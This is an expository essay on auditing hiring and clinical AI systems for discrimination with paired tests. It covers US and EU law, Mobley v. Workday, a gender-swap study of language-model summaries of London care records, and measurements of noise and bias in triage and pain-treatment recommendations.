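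Testing online services carries a second risk, because most forbid false accounts in their terms of service. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, post fictitious vacancies, and see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under this Act. The judge reasoned that such terms are long, subject to change and seldom read, and that criminal enforcement would let every website owner define what counts as a crime.

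The ruling gives auditors limited protection. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the group that acted for the researchers, calls it just one judge's opinion and notes that no court order came with it. The judge also left open whether a company could withdraw permission by sending a particular researcher a letter telling them to stop, and said that breaking the terms might have consequences under civil law. In LinkedIn's long dispute with hiQ Labs, a firm that copied public profiles, for example, an appeals court doubted that the copying broke the computer crime law, but in 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

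The simplest way for testers to protect themselves is to get permission. A hospital buying a triage system can write into the contract that it may test the system with fictitious patients and publish the results. Outsiders without such an agreement can at least limit the harm they do. Wilson and Mislove intended to label every false profile and vacancy as fake, so that no job seeker would waste time on one. That precaution matters more in healthcare, where an unlabelled fictitious emergency could take a nurse away from a real one. But labels can spoil the test if the software reads them, so it is better to test a separate copy of the deployed configuration that no patient or clinician depends on.

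### What a paired difference proves

US law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and a plaintiff generally has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and the plaintiff does not have to prove intent.

A paired test is well suited to showing disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the usual test of causation changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, which could also describe a paired test. When an employer treats matched applicants differently, a court may infer the motive from the difference and the surrounding facts. The number of pairs can be very small. Guardian favoured the white applicant in all three pairs, which would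 happen by chance one time in eight if either applicant were equally likely to be favoured. Three pairs are weak statistical evidence, but a court can also consider what Guardian told each applicant and when.

An auditor testing software can run thousands of pairs and be almost certain that a woman's name lowered the score, but perhaps nobody at the employer wanted that or knew about it. Arguably, intent to harm is irrelevant because a system that marks applicants down for being female is using sex as a criterion. The Supreme Court took that approach in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) to an employer's explicit policy of barring fertile women from jobs that involved exposure to lead, to protect any fetus they might carry. But that policy was a deliberate choice, unlike an association that a model picks up in training. The defence that nobody chose the association should weaken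 once an auditor has shown the employer the results and the employer keeps using the software. A dated report of a paired test could therefore help show what the employer knew.

Disparate impact requires different evidence. Suppose hiring software rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment and accepts half of the other applicants. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have such a gap, the software accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough sign of adverse impact. But an auditor who swaps only the name on each résumé will find no difference, because the software ignores names and the test holds constant the employment gap that lowers the women's rate.

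The auditor could instead make the gap itself the difference between the two résumés. That test would show that a gap lowers the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. Combining this with the share of women and men who have one gives the disparity:

$$(0.30-0.10)\times 0.50 = 0.10$$

In this example, the result equals the 10-point difference in acceptance rates. The paired test measures the effect of the feature, and data about real applicants show how common the feature is in each group. An employer could still defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the applicants could reply that a less harmful alternative would have worked equally well.

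Conversely, software might mark women down by a few points because of their names, but if the women who apply are better qualified than the men, both sexes could still pass at the same rate. Comparing pass rates would suggest that the system is fair, while a paired test would show that it treats women worse than equally qualified men. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, but the audit compares rates between groups and would miss this bias.

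### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

Employers often buy their screening software, so an applicant may not know whom to blame. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within minutes. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday in 2023 but none of the employers.

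Title VII applies to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote, and that the law does not distinguish between giving that job to a person and giving it to a program. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Chang argues that the agency theory is sound because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", and that it would not cover a company that supplies a database without scoring anyone.

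In May 2025, Lin provisionally certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, which let other applicants aged 40 and over join. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under the state's rules a vendor is directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software infers ill health from signs such as medical leave. A paired test could examine that allegation by adding a period of medical leave to one of two identical applications.

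The age claim faces an obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. Lin's court has taken the opposite view, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify further classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored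 the people who joined.

These arguments concern whether thousands of people can sue together, but they also matter for auditors, because if every customer configures the software differently, a paired test of one employer's version provides little evidence about the others. The court has so far ruled that a vendor can be sued there as an agent, but it has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

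Applicants may also struggle to obtain a vendor's test results. In an earlier dispute, the court ordered Workday to hand over workforce reports it had filed with the government, because they were relevant to what the company knew about demographic disparities. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* nevertheless describes the ruling as guidance for companies on protecting their bias-testing data. If vendors can withhold those data, plaintiffs will depend more on tests by outsiders.

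### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has withdrawn support for disparate-impact claims while *Mobley* has been in court. In January 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring, which had explained how disparate-impact law applies to selection software. In April 2025, the president directed agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Department of Justice rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, reasoning that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination.

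None of these steps changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute, so applicants can still sue private employers over it, as Chang notes. New York and New Jersey have moved in the opposite direction from these steps, recently adopting their own disparate-impact measures, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

Healthcare is more exposed to the change than employment, because Section 1557 takes its protection against race discrimination from Title VI. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so those rules depended on federal agencies that are no longer interested in enforcing them. This makes paired evidence relatively more useful, because a hospital can't attribute the result to differences between patients.

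### Who has to test healthcare AI

The most specific US duty comes from 45 CFR 92.210, a federal regulation under Section 1557 that covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes any tool, automated or not, that a hospital, clinic or insurer with federal funding uses to support clinical decisions. The regulation forbids discrimination through such tools. It also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but the decision did not remove the duties concerning the other attributes.

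The regulation does not require a paired test or any other particular method. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the regulation in 2024, it said that what counts as reasonable would depend on factors such as the organisation's size, what the developer had disclosed and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. The duty falls on the hospital that uses the tool, although the vendor often knows much more about it.

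The wording also suits older software better than language models. A kidney-function formula with a box for race clearly has race as an input. A language model has no such box when it reads a whole clinical note, but the note will usually mention the patient's sex and age and may hint at ethnicity. The sensible reading is that these are inputs too, since otherwise the duty would not cover the most flexible tools. It is also unclear whether the duty covers AI scribes, because the department excluded administrative uses such as billing and scheduling, and a vendor could say that writing notes is administrative. But clinicians rely on notes when they decide on treatment, so a note that omits symptoms for one group can affect care just as a bad recommendation can.

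Colorado passed the broadest state law on the subject in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including those about healthcare, jobs and housing, and it required most users to carry out yearly impact assessments. Its list of protected attributes included limited proficiency in English, which many discrimination laws do not name. The law exempted some AI recommendations that a clinician must act on before they take effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. A presidential order of December 2025 singled it out for criticism and directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. A narrower Texas law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate. Under that law, a disparate impact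 alone is not enough to show intent.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places more of the burden on the company that builds the system. It classes emergency triage systems, hiring software and AI in medical devices that need outside approval as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must test the systems against measures set in advance. They may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A paired test with fictitious patients needs no real person's data, because the auditor chooses each patient's ethnicity.

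As adopted, the Act applied these duties to triage and hiring systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. This timetable and Colorado's law were under revision during 2026, so a vendor or hospital needs to check the current text before relying on either date.

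### Attributes outside discrimination law

All these laws rely on a list of protected attributes. Section 1557 does not list a patient's employer, insurer or politics. Some local laws cover more, such as Washington, D.C.'s, which protects political affiliation, but coverage is uneven. A triage model that gave worse advice to employees of one company could harm them without breaking any discrimination law, unless they also shared a protected attribute.

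A model can also favour someone who isn't a patient. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with software for keeping medical records. The software could display an alert during a consultation, suggesting that the doctor assess the patient's pain or consider certain treatments. In January 2020, the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations by the US government. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's drugs, and letting the manufacturer's marketing staff help design it. The alert ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered the payments.

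To the doctor, this looked like ordinary medical advice. A paired test that changed the patient's race or sex might have found nothing, because the manufacturer could profit from patients of every kind. An auditor would have needed to suspect a commercial interest and compare the alert with independent treatment guidelines, or with what the software displayed before the manufacturer became involved. Explaining why the advice favoured one type of drug still required evidence of the payments and the negotiations behind them.

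The payments also made the conduct illegal. Prosecutors relied on the federal anti-kickback law, which forbids paying for recommendations of drugs that government health programmes cover. If a language model came to favour the same manufacturer because its training data were full of the company's marketing, patients could receive the same bad advice without anyone taking a bribe. Laws on consumer protection, product safety and medical negligence might still apply, but they generally require proof of a deceptive statement, a defect or an injury to a particular patient. These are hard to prove when each recommendation is defensible by itself and the harm appears only across many thousands of them. A hospital that tests only for the attributes listed in Section 1557 also has no reason to look for favouritism towards a manufacturer.

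## Care records in London: the same case notes summarised for a man and for a woman

Discrimination law protects sex, and titles and pronouns reveal it in almost every sentence of an English social care record. Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager deciding which case to take first may know the person only from a written summary. Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), but it is unclear which models. Rickman's comparison of Gemma and Llama 3 shows what a paired test on real records requires when the output is a paragraph of prose.

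### From 3,046 people to 617 pairs

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from one London authority. Social workers are asked to write a "pen portrait" of the person's needs as part of the authority's needs assessment. He kept portraits of at least 200 words, which left 2,030, then removed duplicates, portraits longer than 500 words and portraits that would describe a different situation if the pronouns were swapped. After a final check on the swapped versions, 617 pairs of original and gender-swapped portraits remained. The originals described 361 women and 256 men, with an average age of 82.5.

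The portraits he removed because of the pronouns included those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example in a history of mastectomy. A mastectomy is so unusual in a man that a model could reasonably summarise his record differently. Leaving such cases out avoids this problem, but the result doesn't show how the models treat women who have had breast cancer or a violent partner. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded its unswappable cases from the paired analysis but kept them in the wider collection, so they remain available for other kinds of test.

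The limit was 500 words because longer texts exhausted the graphics card's memory, and data protection rules kept the real records off larger cloud machines. Longer texts are also harder to swap between sexes. If each 100 words had a 5% chance of mentioning something tied to one sex, a 300-word portrait would have an 86% chance of containing no such mention, and a 5,000-word case file only 8%.

Relatives mentioned in the notes cause a further problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage, instructs its editing model to change wives to husbands and mothers to fathers when it changes the patient's sex. A woman whose husband looks after her becomes a man whose wife looks after him. If the summarising model assumes that wives provide more care than husbands, the pair no longer isolates the effect of the patient's sex. Leaving the husband in place would make the couple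 same-sex, which is also a second difference. An auditor can run both versions to check whether the choice changes the result.

Some attributes are almost impossible to swap in a real record. If an auditor changed a person's age from 84 to 34 in a record about dementia and falls, the summary ought to change. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) tested summaries of medical research, where changing the participants' age would have falsified the study. It therefore used real studies of different age groups and measured how well the summaries preserved the age information. This avoids absurd inputs but gives up the main advantage of pairing, because studies of children and of older people differ in much besides age.

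### How a language model swapped the records

Simple find-and-replace fails on English pronouns, since "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, solved this with fixed rules, using news articles in which annotators had already marked which words referred to which person. They chose not to generate the articles with a language model because its biases could enter the text. Care records don't have these annotations, so Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite each set of case notes with the gender swapped.

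Rickman made each pair in two steps. He first had Llama 3 copy every portrait. It was told to reproduce the text exactly, but it corrected spelling and punctuation. Llama 3 then swapped the sex in the corrected copy. Without the first step, the swapped version would have been tidier than the original, and that difference might have affected the summaries. A separate program then split both versions into sentences and counted the words, ignoring gendered ones such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded any pair whose counts did not match.

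A word count detects additions and deletions, but it misses a one-for-one substitution, such as "weak" for "frail", if only totals are compared. Rickman states, however, that the words he later counted appeared equally often in the male and female originals. Because more of the originals were about women, Llama 3 had rewritten 361 of the male versions and only 256 of the female ones, so any trace left by the rewriting would be more common in the male versions. Analysing the two directions of swap separately would show whether this matters.

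### Testing the measures before using them

Each record went to four models: Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, and two smaller models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised both versions at six maximum lengths:

$$617 \times 2 \times 4 \times 6 = 29{,}616$$

That is 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release instead reported 29,616 pairs, and Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* repeated that figure.

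Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. He measured sentiment (how positive or negative the sentences sound). He counted words belonging to four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language. He also compared how often each word appeared, correcting for the thousands of words tested.

Sentiment scores come from other language models, which may have biases of their own. Rickman therefore tested three sentiment models on the original, unsummarised records. The male and female versions of each record described the same needs, so their scores should have matched. One model, based on DistilBERT, scored the male versions 0.0071 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference far too consistent to be due to chance. Rickman dropped that model and kept the other two, SiEBERT and Regard, which showed no significant difference.

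The size of that error matters because Gemma's summaries differed by 0.0069 on Regard. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but if the rejected model had been used, an unbiased summariser might have looked about as biased as Gemma.

This check detects measures that raise false alarms, but a measure can also miss real bias. Steen and Markert tested for this by building crude summarisers whose behaviour they knew. One picked sentences at random. Another was deliberately sexist, and picked the sentences with the most male words when the article was about sports and the most female words when it was about families. They scored both with a common measure that compares the share of male and female words in the summaries with an even split, where 0 means no bias. On one collection of news, the random summariser scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. Men dominated the source articles, so random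 selection reproduced the imbalance, while the sexist summariser happened to offset it by picking more sentences about women from the family articles.

Adjusting for the make-up of the articles changed the scores to 0.02 and 0.10, which put the two summarisers in the right order. But a third summariser, which merely wrote longer summaries of sports articles, still scored 0.14. Swapped pairs largely avoid this problem because both versions have the same topic. An auditor should still run checks on both identical texts and summaries with a planted bias.

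### What the four models did

Positive numbers in the sentiment columns mean the summaries of women sounded more positive. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Sentiment gap (Regard) | Sentiment gap (SiEBERT) | Themes that differed | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.042* | Physical health, mental health and appearance, all more for men | 34 |
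| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 | None | 0 |
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* | Subjective language, more for men | 21 |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.010* | None | 2 |

Gemma's summaries of men were more negative on both measures. This gap probably works against women, because negative sentences in care records are often about illness and disability, which are the grounds for receiving help. In job references, the same gap would suggest a bias against men. Sentiment scores alone aren't enough to establish who is disadvantaged. The two measures were also barely correlated (0.09), and they gave opposite results for BART.

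Gemma used 15,065 physical-health terms for men and 14,391 for women, or one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. It used 3,623 mental-health terms for men and 3,351 for women, a gap of 8%. Llama 3 used almost the same number of terms for men and women in both categories.

Gemma's totals for subjective language were also nearly identical, at 22,153 for men and 22,143 for women, but an auditor who counted only the totals would have missed differences in individual words that cancelled out. Among the words on Rickman's list for this theme, Gemma used "needs" 447 more times for women, "unable" 97 more times for men, and "happy" 115 more times for men.

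The most frequent of the 34 words was "text", which appeared 5,042 times in summaries of women and 2,726 times in summaries of men. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Mentioning the document adds almost no information and takes up space in a summary that may be limited to 50 tokens.

Rickman describes Gemma as more direct about men. It more often stated what a man could and could not do, and more often wrote that a woman "requires assistance" or manages "despite" her difficulties. This description fits better than saying that Gemma made men sound more disabled, because it used "able" more often for men (848 against 689 for women) as well as "unable" and "complex".

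The gaps in some of the rarer words are weaker evidence than the gap in "text". BART used "land" 18 times for women and never for men, but with six summaries of each record, three records could have supplied all 18. Three records could also have supplied all 18 of Gemma's uses of "disabled" for men, compared with one use for women. For sentiment, Rickman dealt with this problem by drawing 1,000 new samples of whole records and repeating the analysis on each. Gemma's sentiment gap was significant in all 1,000 samples on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. He reports no equivalent check for the word counts.

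### Omission or invention

If a man's summary mentions more illnesses than a woman's, the model may have left some out for her or made some up for him. But Rickman found only 18 invented terms, 11 of them in summaries of women, so they cannot account for the gap of several hundred health terms between Gemma's summaries for men and women.

The summaries often omit details by using vague wording. In Gemma's summary, one man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's version included a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary included a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often omissions this serious occur.

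He checked for invented diagnoses but not for invented descriptions. "Complex" is a judgement, so a model can add it to a medical history without inventing an illness. Part of the gap in the word's use could therefore come from the model adding it to the men's summaries rather than omitting it from the women's. To find out, an auditor would have to check whether the social worker had called the history complex.

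Steen and Markert got a different result with news articles, finding almost no sign that a person's gender affected whether BART, Llama 2 and another summariser mentioned that person. Where gender bias did appear, it was often in invented details, such as BART's description of a woman as the "first female executive" of her company. The studies are compatible because they measured different things. A care summary nearly always mentions its subject, so counting mentions would not have revealed a problem with Gemma.

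A more direct test would check whether each summary includes each fact in the record. If the records contain 1,000 facts, and the summaries keep 90 of them only for the man and 60 only for the woman, the omission gap is 3 percentage points. The auditor can then apply the method for discordant pairs from the résumé studies, but should treat the record as the unit when calculating the uncertainty. Facts from the same record are not independent, since a short summary that includes one has less room for another.

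Someone still has to decide whether "health complications" counts as keeping "delirium". The auditor should write the rule for this before seeing the summaries and hide the patient's sex from whoever applies it. For one of their automated comparisons, Steen and Markert similarly changed every pronoun to "they" and replaced names with neutral markers.

Human graders can also judge whether a difference is justified. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders considered pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. They judged that the answers should have been the same in 91% of cases, but most of the answers differed in content. If graders assess separately whether two answers should differ and whether they do, a reasonable adjustment to the patient is not counted as bias.

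A summary can misrepresent a person's life even when it mentions only real events and conditions. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview in which a man recalled early success at school and then a slide into addiction connected with his family. A model's summary described his whole life as revolving around addiction. Checking the summary against a list of diagnoses would not have caught this, because the addiction was real. The psychology researchers on the study read the interviews in full before rating the summaries, which is slow but catches errors of this kind.

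### From a summary to a care decision

Rickman argues that a manager may give a man priority over a woman with the same needs after reading that he has a "complex medical history" and that she lives in a town house. He expects meeting the person to correct some of this, but not all. Both claims are plausible, but he did not measure whether anyone received less care. Gemma's average differences are also small, and a social worker may well read "requires assistance" and "is unable" as equivalent.

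Researchers could settle the question by giving social workers a set of cases, showing each worker one randomly chosen version of each summary, and asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care it needs. A worker who saw both versions would recognise them, as an employer would recognise the same résumé under two names. The researchers should also present each summary as describing a man to some workers and a woman to others, to separate the effect of Gemma's wording from the workers' own assumptions about men and women.

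Some accounts of the study go beyond its evidence. Engadget's *AI summaries can downplay medical issues for female patients, UK research finds* described the 617 people receiving care as care workers. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an academic article, reports that Gemma turned a woman's cognitive decline and fracture risk into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety", but Rickman's paper contains no such example. BART was the model that used "emotional" more for women, but it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

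### Newer models

Google pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. He also used small versions of the models, with 7 billion parameters for Gemma and 8 billion for Llama 3, so that he could run them on his own hardware. He found bias in Gemma and found no bias in Llama 3, but neither result may hold for larger or later models.

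Research has found sex differences in some later models but not in others. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found no sex effects in GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a slightly better prognosis, by 0.043 points on a five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them a slightly worse one, by 0.014. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also concluded that each model has its own stable pattern of sex bias. Letting the models decline to state a patient's sex made them assign one less often, but differences in their diagnoses remained.

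Both of those studies tested clinical judgements. Subbiah and colleagues, like Rickman, examined summaries, in their case of 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. They left the interviews unaltered and compared the themes a model identified with and without the speaker's race and gender stated in the prompt. This avoids the problems of swapping, but the interviews themselves may reveal the speaker's race and gender, so the comparison measures only the effect of stating them. They found racial and gender bias, including stereotypes about men's emotional expression.

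Published studies may make disparities look more common than they are. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed research up to July 2024 and found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported a disparity. They caution that journals publish negative results less often. Llama 3's even-handed summaries might have attracted little notice if the same study had not also tested Gemma.

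None of these later studies repeats the test on care records, but a council could run it on the model it uses. Rickman could not share the real case notes, so he published his code with about 400 artificial ones, which produced the same broad pattern for both Gemma and Llama 3. Councils do not appear to be doing much such testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities (Government Transformation, *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*) and warned that authorities were not fully assessing risks such as bias (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*).

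## Pain treatment and emergency triage: when a difference exceeds a model's own noise

Prescriptions and triage levels are easier to compare than written summaries because an auditor can subtract one from another. Telling whether the patient's attribute caused a difference is harder, because the same difference might have appeared if the auditor had submitted one version twice.

Pain treatment is an obvious place to look for bias. No laboratory test measures pain, so clinicians rely on what patients report and how they behave. In the United States, patients from racial minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that, in one study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. A language model trained on text from this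 health system could learn these disparities.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, ran one of the largest tests of models' medical decisions. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases, then gave nine other models each case in 24 versions. One version left out the patient's background, and each of the others added a description such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income. The models answered four questions about each version, 432,000 answers in all. The study as published in 2025 had 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, and its findings held up after correction for the number of comparisons.

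The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. Differences in urgency were much smaller. Across all nine models, describing the patient as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the differences may be defensible, since a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, which is harder to justify.

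Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But in *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that an overall rate can stay the same while individual decisions change. For example, a model could send 30 of 100 patients to urgent care on every run, but a different 30 each time.

### How often the same case gets a different decision

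Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a case in several steps. The agent assigned a triage level, ordered tests, read the results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed drugs and wrote up the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical wording, then compared six yes-or-no decisions between every pair of runs of the same case. This gave 4,320 comparisons (16 cases × 6 decisions × 45 pairs of runs). With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

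The noise floor was lowest, at 2.2%, for moving the patient to intensive care and highest, at 17.9%, for advising caution with controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for when caution was appropriate, so the higher figure may partly reflect a vague question. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs, so all the noise came from the other 21.

Across six models, the average noise floor ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 Mini). These two are the smallest models of known size, so an auditor can't assume that one model's noise floor applies to another, even one of similar size.

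Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing the attribute changes the decision. In *EQUITRIAGE*, swapping the patient's gender gave flip rates between 9.9% and 43.8%, depending on the model. A flip rate includes the noise as well as any effect of the attribute. To separate them, let *p<sub>a</sub>* and *p<sub>b</sub>* be the probabilities that the system says yes to each version of a case. Two runs of the first version differ with probability 2*p<sub>a</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*), which is its noise floor. One run of each version gives different answers with probability

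$$p_a(1-p_b)+p_b(1-p_a)=\underbrace{p_a(1-p_a)+p_b(1-p_b)}_{\text{average of the two noise floors}}+(p_a-p_b)^2$$

The attribute therefore adds only the square of its effect to the flip rate. Suppose a system recommends an opioid with probability 0.55 when a patient is described as a man and 0.45 when the same patient is described as a woman. The noise floor is 49.5% for both versions, and the flip rate between them is 50.5%. The woman's ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate only one point above the noise floor. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this small gap that the system is fair.

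The direction of the flips is much more informative. In 1,000 independent pairs like this one, about 300 would favour the man and 200 the woman. If a fair coin were tossed 500 times, a split that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 attempts. The résumé tests use this same comparison of discordant pairs. It needs no separate measurement of the noise, because noise alone is equally likely to favour either version. But if the attribute helps women in some cases and men in others, the directions cancel out, and the auditor has to run both versions of each case many times to find the effect.

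A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. The decision changed in six of 24 comparisons between a reference patient and a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but it also changed in five of 24 comparisons between identical descriptions. They later discovered that the reference prompt contained extra wording that the other versions lacked, which they had added when resubmitting a request the model had declined. A negative control with identical inputs helps reveal noise, but the auditor also has to compare the prompts the system actually received.

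An auditor should test a model at the settings that will be used with patients, because methods that reduce noise also change the system under test. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated noise in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and reduced it from 10.0% to 2.4% in a model hosted by an outside company. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced it from 8.7% to 5.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, and changing the patient's sex moves the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%. Ordinary sampling would give the two patients nearly equal treatment, but at temperature zero the model would always refuse one and accept the other.

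### Two studies of pain treatment

Young and Matthews measured the noise floor as well as the effects of race and sex. Their first study used six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was a man or a woman and was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four open-weight models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Young and Matthews then compared the responses for the other seven versions with those for the White man.

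In a trial run, the cases included the patient's pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that number in every response, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. An audit built on those cases would have found almost no bias because the models were barely assessing the pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg.

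The researchers paired the responses on the random seed as well as on the case. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices a program makes, so two runs with the same seed use the same random numbers. This can remove a lot of noise. The model Ministral 3 changed its pain rating in 35% of comparisons where only the seed differed, but in 5% where only the stated identity differed. Fixing the seed made almost no difference for half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those with extended reasoning switched on. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning gives two responses more opportunities to diverge, after which the same random numbers apply to different text.

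The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, among them GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. In each case, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between the White man and another identity. None remained significant after they corrected for the total number of comparisons.

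The models differed from one another much more than any of them differed between patients. On the same Q-Pain cases with the same White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The 6% came from a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer. A higher-precision copy from an online provider recommended the high dose in 31% of responses. The two copies also ran on different software, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A hospital that relied on a published audit of "Gemma 3" might therefore be using a copy that recommends doses quite differently from the one audited.

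### Putting a bound on a difference

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly explain the data, not that the true difference is zero. In the first pain study, no opioid difference was significant, but with only six cases, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between men and women among the emergency patients.

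An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. Only precise data can overturn this assumption. If *d̂* is the estimated difference and *SE* its standard error, the test at the 5% level requires

$$\hat d-1.645\,SE>-m \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d+1.645\,SE<m$$

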